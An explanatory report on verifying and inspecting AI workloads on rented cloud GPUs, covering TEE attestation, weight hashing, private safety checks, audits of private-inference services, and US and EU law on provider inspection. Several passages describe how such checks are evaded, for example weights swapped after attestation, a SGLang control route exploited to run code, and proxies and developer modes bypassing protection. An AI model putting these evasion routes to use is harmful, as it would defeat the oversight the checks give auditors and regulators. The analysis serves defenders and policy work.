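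Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected inference. That estimate now looks pessimistic, since NVIDIA measured an average slowdown of about 4% on its B300 GPUs. A more lasting problem is that attestation can't make a bad test informative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the science of evaluations immature and warns that many important properties may be impossible to verify even with secure hardware.

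The prototype also relied on AWS to sign its reports. AWS is both the cloud provider and the hardware designer, so this is less useful to a customer who distrusts AWS. Someone with a stolen signing key, like those extracted in the 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD processors, could also forge reports. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which signature to trust. But this would put the weights and questions in several TEEs, and breaking any one TEE could expose both.

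**Amounts of computation.** The provider can already use its billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. Proving a more exact figure is harder, partly because NVIDIA's confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that a data center keep a record of what its chips did, prove as many entries as it can, and then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

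The customer with 1,024 H100s has 737,280 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If it could prove that 90% of them went to an approved inference program, the remaining 73,728 could supply at most about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP at the 16-bit peak, under 3% of the EU's threshold. Because each report describes a machine only at the moment of signing, the customer would need regular reports from every server. The program would also have to be incapable of training.

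The same work also suggests re-running a sample of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust, or fitting each chip with a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The secure processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. One version might take less than two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips, but most of the report's verification methods need years of research. A provider owns the hardware, so it could install such devices itself, and they might then report directly to an inspector rather than through the customer.

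Zero-knowledge proofs offer a cryptographic alternative to trusted hardware. They let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says such a proof can guarantee that a particular model produced an output, but that it slows inference by several orders of magnitude. If inference were a thousand times slower, a five-second answer would take about 83 minutes.

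**Training data.** To prove which data went into a model, the customer would have to train it inside a TEE that hashed the data as it arrived. This is plausible for fine-tuning on one eight-GPU server, but much less plausible for a frontier training run, because confidential GPUs have lacked the fast direct links between servers that large runs need.

### Weights that load after the check

If a protected program downloads its model after passing the check, the verifier doesn't know which model is answering users, even though the program's hash is on the approved list and the signature is genuine. Such systems normally work this way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose program that can load many models, partly because anyone can inspect the program's files, so weights stored there wouldn't stay secret. The tutoring company and the fraudster could both present this program's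 hash while running different models.

Schnabl and colleagues solve this by hashing the weights during loading and including the result in the report. This works only if nobody can change the weights afterwards, but ordinary serving software may allow such changes. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, has a control route for updating the weights of a running model. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that this route can also run data it receives as code.

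The company NEAR AI ran SGLang inside its TEEs without setting the password meant to protect the control routes. In November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in NEAR AI's own proxy, the program that receives outside requests, to reach one of these routes and run malicious code. Comparing the software's hash with the expected value could not have stopped the attack, because the flaws were in the software NEAR AI had chosen to run.

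A verifier who wants to know which model runs throughout a rental therefore has to read the program's source code. The verifier needs to confirm that the program hashes everything it loads, including any small LoRA additions to the model, and that it offers no way to swap the weights or run new code later.

### Modified models and the customer's purpose

If someone changes one of a model's 70 billion weights by a tiny amount, the model will behave almost exactly as before but have a completely different hash. Matching hashes are very strong evidence that two sets of weights are identical, but mismatched hashes don't show whether the sets differ in one weight or all of them.

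This makes lists of hashes awkward to use as rules. A customer could easily evade a ban on certain hashes by changing one weight. A list of permitted hashes would be much harder to evade, but it would exclude the software company's assistant, since nobody else has its fine-tuned weights.

Schnabl and colleagues offer a partial answer, a design in which a TEE can load a model, compress it and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. They suggest that the same step could cover fine-tuning, which would let the company prove that its assistant derives from a particular public model. But an audit of one version is only a rough guide to another, because a few hours of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. Compression may also matter. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed Llama model in the TEE scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one on the GPU scored 58.9%, although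 differences in the setup may explain part of the gap.

A hash doesn't show what the customer wants the model for. The tutor and the fraudster in the earlier example would present matching hashes. A signed record of each prompt and answer, as in *Attestable Audits*, could help a user prove later that a model gave a particular answer, but it wouldn't show what anyone did with that answer.

### Safety checks without human readers

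A safety filter can reveal more about a workload's purpose than a hash can, because it can examine prompts and answers for signs of harmful use. On rented GPUs, the customer installs the serving software and decides whether to include a filter. The most developed private checks come from companies that offer their own hosted models. These companies design the checks and choose what counts as misuse, and the hardware supplier need not be involved.

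OpenAI offers some business customers zero data retention, meaning it doesn't keep their prompts and answers after processing them. Its existing checks for these customers examine each exchange separately, so they can overlook misuse that is visible only across many exchanges, such as when people coordinate several accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which automated programs look for such patterns across related exchanges.

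The customer stores the content on its own systems or, in an option still under development in August 2026, on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys the customer controls. When the programs flag content, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal. The exception is images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for its staff to review because the law requires it to report them.

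Anthropic announced a similar system in September 2026. It had begun keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model to detect misuse spread over several sessions, and many companies in regulated industries objected. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the new system will let customers keep these records in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Its programs will search the records for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials, and send any flags directly to the customer without an Anthropic employee having to review them. This should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, but it would be of little use if the customer itself were the culprit, because the customer would receive the warning.

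Neither announcement describes the check as running in a TEE or offers customers an attestation of it, so customers rely mainly on the companies' descriptions of what the programs send back. OpenAI has started to add hardware protection for the model itself. In November 2026 it began testing Private Inference, which processes prompts and answers in attested confidential hardware, with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Private Safety Processing is a companion to Private Inference.

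If the check were also inside the TEE, customers could verify that it releases only a category and a severity, and a regulator that received the report could verify that the check was present. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Tetali argues on similar grounds that there need not be a trade-off between safety and privacy.

A safety check would also complicate the design. The design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 paper includes no such check, and it requires the protected program to do nothing with users' data beyond what inference needs. A safety check reads every prompt and sends something out, so users would have to trust more code. Each update to the check would change the program's hash, so verifiers would have to approve the program again. If the company published the check's rules for outsiders to examine, a fraudster could study them too. If it loaded the rules as secret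 data after start-up, verifiers would face the same problem as with unmeasured weights.

### How outsiders audit private inference

Several smaller companies already sell private inference on open-weight models and invite outsiders to check it. Miller, who has audited some of these services, explains the basic method. An auditor compares the service's attestation reports with the hashes of its published source code. Public logs preserve older reports, so the auditor can also check what ran on a particular day. The auditor then looks for gaps, such as a setting that lets whoever controls the host change what the machine runs or can connect to without changing the report.

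One such gap contributed to a breach at Phala, a company that sells only TEE-based inference. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. As a result, OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to providers, disconnected three companies, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attack also went through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. A developer had reported similar bypasses at Phala before. Miller notes that OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and has sent none since November 11.

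Auditors came very close to preventing the NEAR AI attack. The company teemoon, which makes an app for the service, had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. In August it noticed that SGLang's control routes didn't require a password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those routes and the internet. But teemoon missed the flaw in the proxy and didn't realize that one of the routes could run code.

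Another problem was outside the protected machine. Venice, which resells other companies' private inference, encrypts users' conversations, but the key for encrypting each answer is sent outside that encryption, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. Someone who controlled that server could substitute their own key and read the answers. Volunteers had done four reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, and missed this.

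Most of this auditing is unpaid. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a component that NEAR AI and Phala both use. Miller knows of no bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) that covers the services. A provider or regulator that accepted attestation reports from customers in general would have far more code to check, because every customer on a rented machine can write its own serving program.

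## The privacy case against deeper inspection

A customer that doesn't want to prove what it is doing can usually decline. A provider or a government might then want to inspect the workload itself by reading its content. The case against letting them do so has four premises:

1. Workloads contain material that customers can reasonably expect to keep private.
2. Finding out what a model is for requires reading that material or building a way to read it.
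3. People would misuse or steal this access, or extend it to new purposes.
4. The gain in safety isn't large enough to justify the harm.

If all four hold, neither providers nor governments should go beyond metadata. Each is more convincing against some kinds of inspection than against others.

### Whose secrets a workload holds

The software company with eight GPUs keeps its modified weights, its fine-tuning data and its users' conversations on the rented server. Lu notes that training data often includes confidential or identifiable information, particularly in health care and finance. The assistant's users may have the best claim to privacy. They have no contract with the provider and may not know it exists, so they can hardly have agreed to let it read their prompts.

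Advocates of oversight reply that other industries already have to monitor their customers. Banks must verify customers' identities, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones. Heim and Egan modeled their proposal for cloud providers on those rules. A company that rents a thousand GPUs is arguably comparable to a business moving millions of dollars, and so has a weaker claim to privacy than a person writing a diary.

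The comparison with banks is a good argument for checking large customers but a poor one for reading prompts. A bank sees the amount, date and recipient of each payment, but it doesn't read its customers' letters. The closest equivalent to payment records in a data center is the record providers already keep of who rented which machines and for how long.

### Whether anyone has to read it

The second premise is mostly true of a customer's purpose. From metadata alone, the tutoring company and the fraudster could look identical.

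Some questions can be answered without inspecting workloads. A regulator who wants to know whether a Chinese company is renting enough chips to train a large model needs the name of the customer's owner and the number of chips rented. Complaints from victims can also reveal a customer's purpose. Defenders of inspection can fairly answer that complaints come after the harm, and that nobody may complain about a model whose owner is still developing it in secret.

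"Building a way to read it" means something different on an ordinary VM than on a confidential one. On an ordinary VM, the hypervisor can already read memory, and Google does so commercially to find mining software. A government that wanted more scanning would mainly be ordering new searches. On a confidential VM, the provider has no such access, so somebody would have to weaken the hardware or software that protects the memory. Arguments about "backdoors", meaning deliberate ways around a system's security, therefore apply much better to confidential VMs.

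If the government ordered scans of ordinary VMs, customers with something to hide could move to confidential VMs, which would give officials a reason to restrict or weaken those too.

### Misuse, theft and new purposes

NVIDIA made the best-known recent statement of the third premise in August 2025. Some US lawmakers wanted chips to have built-in controls against smuggling, and Chinese officials had questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors in its chips. David Reber, the company's chief security officer, replied in a blog post that its GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. His main example was the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government design that encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed.

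NVIDIA has a commercial interest here, since foreign customers may not buy chips they think Washington can control. Reber was also writing about controls inside chips, not a provider's hypervisor. But there is good evidence that outsiders break into systems built for official access. In 2004 and 2005, intruders turned on wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network equipment and listened to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In November 2024, US agencies said that hackers linked to China had broken into American phone companies and copied information subject to court-ordered police requests.

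Cloud providers' record gives little reason to expect that they would keep inspection data secure. In SemiAnalysis's tests, a provider's dashboard leaked other customers' measurements. It didn't expose prompts, but an inspection system with the same flaw might.

Access granted for one purpose can also be used for another, even if no one breaks in. With new fingerprints, Google's cryptomining scanner could search for a banned model or a dissident's writing, and the customer might not notice the change.

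The best reply is that if the danger of theft were decisive, nobody should rent an ordinary VM either. Hypervisors that can read memory have existed for decades, and most customers accept them. Opponents of inspection can answer that a legal duty to inspect would make things worse in two ways. Providers that now seldom read customers' memory would routinely collect prompts and store results worth stealing. Customers would also lose the choice to opt out, whereas Google's customers can switch its scanner off. The word "would" in the third premise is still too strong for any single provider, but some misuse or theft seems very likely across a whole industry over many years.

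### How much safety inspection would buy

Lu doubts that broad inspection would work well enough to be justified. Only a small part of the data on a cloud could concern a dangerous model. Malicious customers could split a large job into pieces or encrypt their own data, and some harmful models need little computing power. Someone who poisons a trained model with a small change might never do anything a provider would recognize as a large training run.

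Even with full access, inspectors would have to read much more about each customer to tell a teacher's sample scam email from a fraudster's real one, so customers would lose more privacy just where inspection becomes useful.

Supporters of inspection can accept all this and still think it worthwhile. If one customer in 10,000 were developing a weapon that could kill a great many people, finding that customer might justify reading the prompts of the other 9,999. Disagreements about inspection are often about how likely such a case is, and whether a capable attacker would still use an ordinary VM at a company that inspects its customers. The fourth premise is therefore the hardest to settle. The evidence for evasion is fairly good, since customer-held keys and confidential VMs are already on sale, but nobody has comparable evidence of how many dangerous projects inspection would catch.

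### What the US Constitution might forbid

Lu examines how two amendments to the US Constitution might limit a government that ordered providers to monitor their customers. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the First protects free speech, including the right not to speak. Courts have not settled how either applies to AI workloads in the cloud, so Lu argues from cases about phones, email and images of child abuse.

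Both amendments restrict the government, not private companies. A provider that reads a customer's files may break its contract or a privacy statute, but it can violate the Fourth Amendment only if it is acting as the government's agent.

The Supreme Court has given no clear test for when a company's search counts as a government search, so lower courts have made their own. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. Others ask whether the government compelled the search. Federal law requires online platforms to report child abuse images they discover, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was therefore not a government agent when it compared hashes of customers' files with those of known images. Another appeals court accepted that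 Facebook had its own business reasons for searching, with little evidence beyond the company's statement.

Cloud providers could make a similar claim, since their rules already ban fraud and other illegal uses. But Lu finds no public sign that the leading providers examine the details of the models their customers train. A provider that started doing so only because a new law required it would struggle to show a business reason of its own. The Fourth Amendment becomes more likely to apply as a law requires more of providers.

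Appeals courts disagree on whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has looked at. A classifier's flag on the software company's server might therefore let investigators read the underlying data without a warrant in one part of the country but not in another.

The Fourth Amendment protects people only where they have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that encryption can create that expectation, much as locking a briefcase does, and cites a court that compared encrypted files to closed containers.

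The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued the opposite in 2001. According to Lu, Kerr compared encryption to writing in code or a foreign language, neither of which the Fourth Amendment has historically protected. If police lawfully hold a letter in an unfamiliar language, they don't need a warrant to translate it. Other scholars reply that a clever reader can work out a code, but nobody can guess a modern encryption key, so encryption keeps people out as a lock does.

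Lu adds that the Supreme Court has since changed its approach to digital data. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, partly because phones hold so much data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it protected records of where a phone had been, even though the phone company held them. Those decisions weaken Kerr's prediction that courts would apply the old rules for physical objects to the internet, but they don't directly resolve the question about encryption.

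How a customer's data is encrypted could matter as much as the legal analogy. Kerr's comparison fits police who already have encrypted files and want to read them. It fits less well if a provider reads prompts from an ordinary VM's memory, because the prompts are already unencrypted there and the dispute is about access to them. Lu's lock analogy is also weak when the provider manages the key. It is strongest for a customer who has paid for a confidential VM and keeps its own keys.

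**Usage records.** Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it in 1979 to the phone numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business. Lower courts have extended it to internet addresses.

Lu draws the line at the same place for cloud computing. The amount of computing a customer bought, its usage logs and the machines assigned to it probably have no protection, while encrypted content probably keeps its protection. This line works for billing records but is less clear for detailed telemetry. Courts declined to protect internet addresses partly because an address reveals nothing about the substance of a message, but researchers have inferred the topics of conversations from packet sizes and timing. A customer could argue that such logs are more like the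 location records in *Carpenter* than a list of phone numbers, though no court appears to have decided the question.

Some courts have also held that customers gave up their expectation of privacy by accepting a company's terms of service. Others, including the appeals court in *United States v. Warshak*, have held that customers can give a company access to their accounts without losing their privacy from the police. Lu thinks the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google are probably too general to count as consent. CoreWeave's standard terms, which reserve a right to read and disclose information, would give the government a better argument. Kerr, though skeptical about encryption, sides with customers here and thinks terms of service should be irrelevant to consent.

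A provider could challenge a reporting duty under the First Amendment. Courts usually allow the government to require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. Lu expects a duty to report names, payments or the size of a training run to pass this test. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help hackers might not, because the provider would be giving an opinion.

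A duty to build a backdoor would raise the harder question of whether forcing a company to write software is compelled speech. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that the order compelled speech, and civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Apple. The FBI got into the phone another way, so no court gave a final answer.

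Lu argues that a cloud provider's encryption software expresses its public commitment to privacy, and that forcing the provider to undermine that software would make it contradict itself. Courts have treated some encryption code as speech, but the most famous of those decisions was later withdrawn, and the cases concerned academics sharing code with one another. Critics say that code isn't speech if it merely makes a machine do something. That objection seems strong to the extent that customers never read the code. Lu argues more persuasively that a backdoor into every customer's data is much broader than an order to unlock one suspect's phone, and that courts demand a close fit between a law that compels speech and its purpose.

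Constitutional arguments may also be weakest for the customers Congress worries about most. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by US agents. It is unclear how far that reasoning applies to a foreign company's data on a server inside the United States.

### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

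The US government has come close to requiring providers to know what their customers train. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American companies that rent out virtual machines or bare-metal servers to check the identity of foreign customers and report some of their AI training.

Providers would have had to verify a foreign customer's identity before opening an account, and find out about anyone who owned at least a quarter of the customer or had substantial control over it. They would have kept these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Customers whose owners were all American would have been exempt, but providers would have had to check every customer's ownership to find them.

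A provider would have had 15 days to file a report if it had "knowledge" that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The table shows how much of that report the provider could have filled in from its own records.

| What the report or the decision to file it required | Where the provider could get it |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses | Account records, once verified |
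| People who own or control the customer | Documents from the customer |
| Type of chip | The provider's own inventory |
| Estimated number of operations | Billing records give a ceiling |
| Start and expected end of training | Rental dates give a rough idea; the customer knows the plan |
| How the customer protects its weights, and any thefts in the past four years | The customer |
| Whether the model meets the technical conditions for reporting | The customer, or inspection of the workload |

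The last row caused most of the legal difficulty. Lu objects that Commerce would have made providers flag models by their abilities without explaining how to assess them. This is only partly fair, because under the proposal a model would count if it met technical conditions that Commerce was to publish separately. Providers might have been able to comply using metadata and a few questions if those conditions had been limits on size or computation, but they could not have done so if the conditions had been about the model's abilities.

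Lu also concludes that the proposal wouldn't have turned providers into government agents, because it required them only to report what they knew, not to search. The text supports this, but other parts of it could have encouraged providers to search. Providers would have had to describe each year the tools they used to detect such training runs, which would presumably have put some pressure on companies without tools to get them. The proposal also borrowed its definition of "knowledge" from export law, where it includes awareness of a high probability and can be inferred from deliberate avoidance of the facts. A provider that chose not to look could not be sure that ignorance would protect it. The maximum criminal penalty was 20 years in prison.

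A provider could have avoided the identity checks, but not the training reports, by running an approved program to detect abuse. Commerce would have considered how far the provider cooperated with law enforcement when deciding whether to approve the program. A customer whose data reached the police through such a program could argue that the government had encouraged the search.

Commerce first asked for comments on identity checks in 2021, and Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the 2024 proposed rule responded to them. Lu cites two of those comments, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. They warned that malicious customers could evade the checks by lying, using stolen documents, hiding behind shell companies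 or buying access to an account that someone else had already verified. Honest customers would then bear most of the burden of the checks.

The proposal had not become a final rule by March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the training reports. The identity checks still had a legal basis because they rested on a separate order Trump had signed in January 2021. But Congress and the Commerce Department turned to other measures.

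### What Washington did in 2026

On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill would let the government apply export controls when a foreign person uses controlled chips over a network. That month, it still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026).

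A separate draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated January 11 and carrying Congressman Josh Gottheimer's name, returned to identity checks. It would require providers to verify their foreign customers and tell the intelligence agencies when a customer had ties to certain foreign entities. The draft would not require providers to inspect workloads. But Commerce would have to report every year what share of customers from those entities had "malicious intent", which would take information that isn't in a passport or a company register.

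In June, Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a release from Gottheimer's office, says the bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. It says companies generally may not disclose customers' content or records to the government now, so a provider that reports its suspicions takes a legal risk. In the same release, however, Moolenaar said the bill would require companies to verify their users' identities. Voluntary reporting would make it easier for providers to argue that they weren't government agents. It would also leave each company to decide how much suspicion justified handing over a customer's records.

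The Commerce Department acted first. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On November 19, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed that gap in export controls with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Because this is an interim final rule, it took effect at once while the department continued to accept comments.

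Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is based there. An overseas data center that starts serving such companies later also needs a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the 90-day period for data centers already doing so to get a license runs until mid-February 2027.

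"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For the H100 at 16 bits, that is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

About 760 H100s therefore reach the limit. The earlier customer with 1,024 would be well over it, at about 16.2 million, while the company with eight would be at about 1% of the limit. Switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't change these totals, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

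A provider can do this calculation from its rental records without inspecting any machines. Establishing ownership is harder, because under the rule, data centers are expected to investigate direct and indirect control by companies in the listed countries. A Chinese company could also divide its work among unconnected data centers, although the rule adds together sites that operate as one. The limit also applies to computing power at any one time, so a customer with slightly fewer than 760 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at 40% utilization, just under the EU's threshold for a single model.

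One exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. The rule does not require a license for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. A Chinese retailer could rent 1,024 H100s for this purpose and then train a language model on them. Its rental record would look the same, and a classifier would be of limited use because recommender systems also need training. The provider could ask for a written assurance, or for an attestation from a confidential VM if the retailer had one. Otherwise it would have to trust the customer or inspect the workload. The rule's summary mentions due diligence on customers and their owners, not workload inspection, but this exemption gives providers a reason to seek more information than metadata contains.

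### What European law allows

European Union law protects customers' content mainly through duties on the provider. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. In the example, the software company is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use its users' prompts. The provider is normally a "processor", which handles the data on the company's behalf. It may do so only on the company's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise.

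Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, treat a hosting company as a processor even if it stores only encrypted files that it can't read. A provider that began reading prompts to look for misuse would be deciding for itself why the data is processed, so it would become a controller for that work and need its own legal justification.

The GDPR doesn't prevent every kind of inspection. It doesn't cover a workload with no personal data, such as a simulation of airflow over a wing. It also lets governments pass laws that require some processing, as long as those laws respect fundamental rights. The provider is already the controller of its own billing and account records, so it can use them for fraud checks if it has a proper justification and keeps no more than it needs.

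The Digital Services Act addresses government orders more directly. Article 8 forbids any general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. The law's introduction gives cloud computing as an example of hosting, so Article 8 should cover the weights and conversations that a customer keeps on a provider's disks. Whether it covers a running model is less certain, because the law defines hosting as storing information and doesn't mention computation. A government might argue that monitoring computation falls outside the ban. The customer could answer that prompts are stored in the machine's memory, so the ban applies to any general requirement that the provider read them.

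Article 8 stops governments from imposing general monitoring, but it doesn't stop a provider from monitoring voluntarily. Authorities can still order a provider to act against specific illegal content or to hand over information about a specific customer. An identity check doesn't monitor stored information, so a European version of the 2024 proposal's first half would probably not conflict with Article 8. The second half might conflict if providers could comply only by searching every customer's workloads.

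A US reporting duty could also conflict with European law. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that access would break EU or member-state law. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data in response to foreign orders. An American provider with a data center in Frankfurt might therefore face a US government demand that it could not lawfully meet in Germany.

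For large models, the EU has so far avoided much of this problem by relying on developers to report themselves. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer knows its total across all providers, so it can report without anyone inspecting its workloads. It could also lie, and a cloud provider's billing records would be a useful check on its report.

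### Narrower designs

Most people who want providers to do more are not proposing that providers read every prompt. The measures below are less intrusive and can be combined.

| Measure | What stays private | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | All content and most metadata | Shell companies and borrowed accounts |
| Size thresholds | Small customers' affairs | Split jobs, and harmful models that need little computing |
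| Short retention of detailed logs | Old clues to what users asked | Slow investigations may find the logs gone |
| Warrants for individual customers | Everyone else's content | Somebody must already have grounds for suspicion |
| Independent review of searches | Whatever the reviewers rule out | Doesn't prevent theft by an outsider |

Identity checks and size thresholds work best together. A provider that used only identity checks would collect documents from every small company with a chatbot. If it asked for proof of ownership only from customers renting more than, say, 100 GPUs, a company renting eight would never have to provide any. Lu recommends limiting reports to objective usage figures and transaction records for similar reasons, but acknowledges that what is easiest to measure is not always what is most closely connected with danger.

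Retention periods could differ by type of record. To calculate the compute used in a 286-day training run, a provider needs monthly totals of GPU-hours going back at least that long, but not the size and timing of every packet. A provider could keep the totals for two years and delete the packet logs after a week or so, unless a specific investigation required them. The 2024 proposal set a minimum of two years for identity records but no maximum, which gave providers little reason to delete anything.

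Requiring a warrant addresses much of the privacy argument, because a judge has to find good reason to suspect a particular customer before anyone reads its content. With a warrant, the provider could copy the memory or disk of an ordinary VM. If the customer used a confidential VM and held the key, investigators would have to get the prompts from the customer. Some officials will find this unacceptable, and the dispute over Apple's phone could recur over a server. But an order to help with one machine is easier to defend than a permanent weakness in all of them, as long as the help doesn't create a tool that works on every machine.

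Independent review is most useful where a provider already scans memory. Outside reviewers could approve each new fingerprint before the scanner used it and check the logs afterwards. This would make it harder for the provider to extend a search for mining software to other things without being noticed. The reviewers would need the technical skill to understand the fingerprints and enough independence to refuse some of them. They could also publish how many customers each search flagged and how many of those flags were wrong, which would help settle whether the fourth premise is true.
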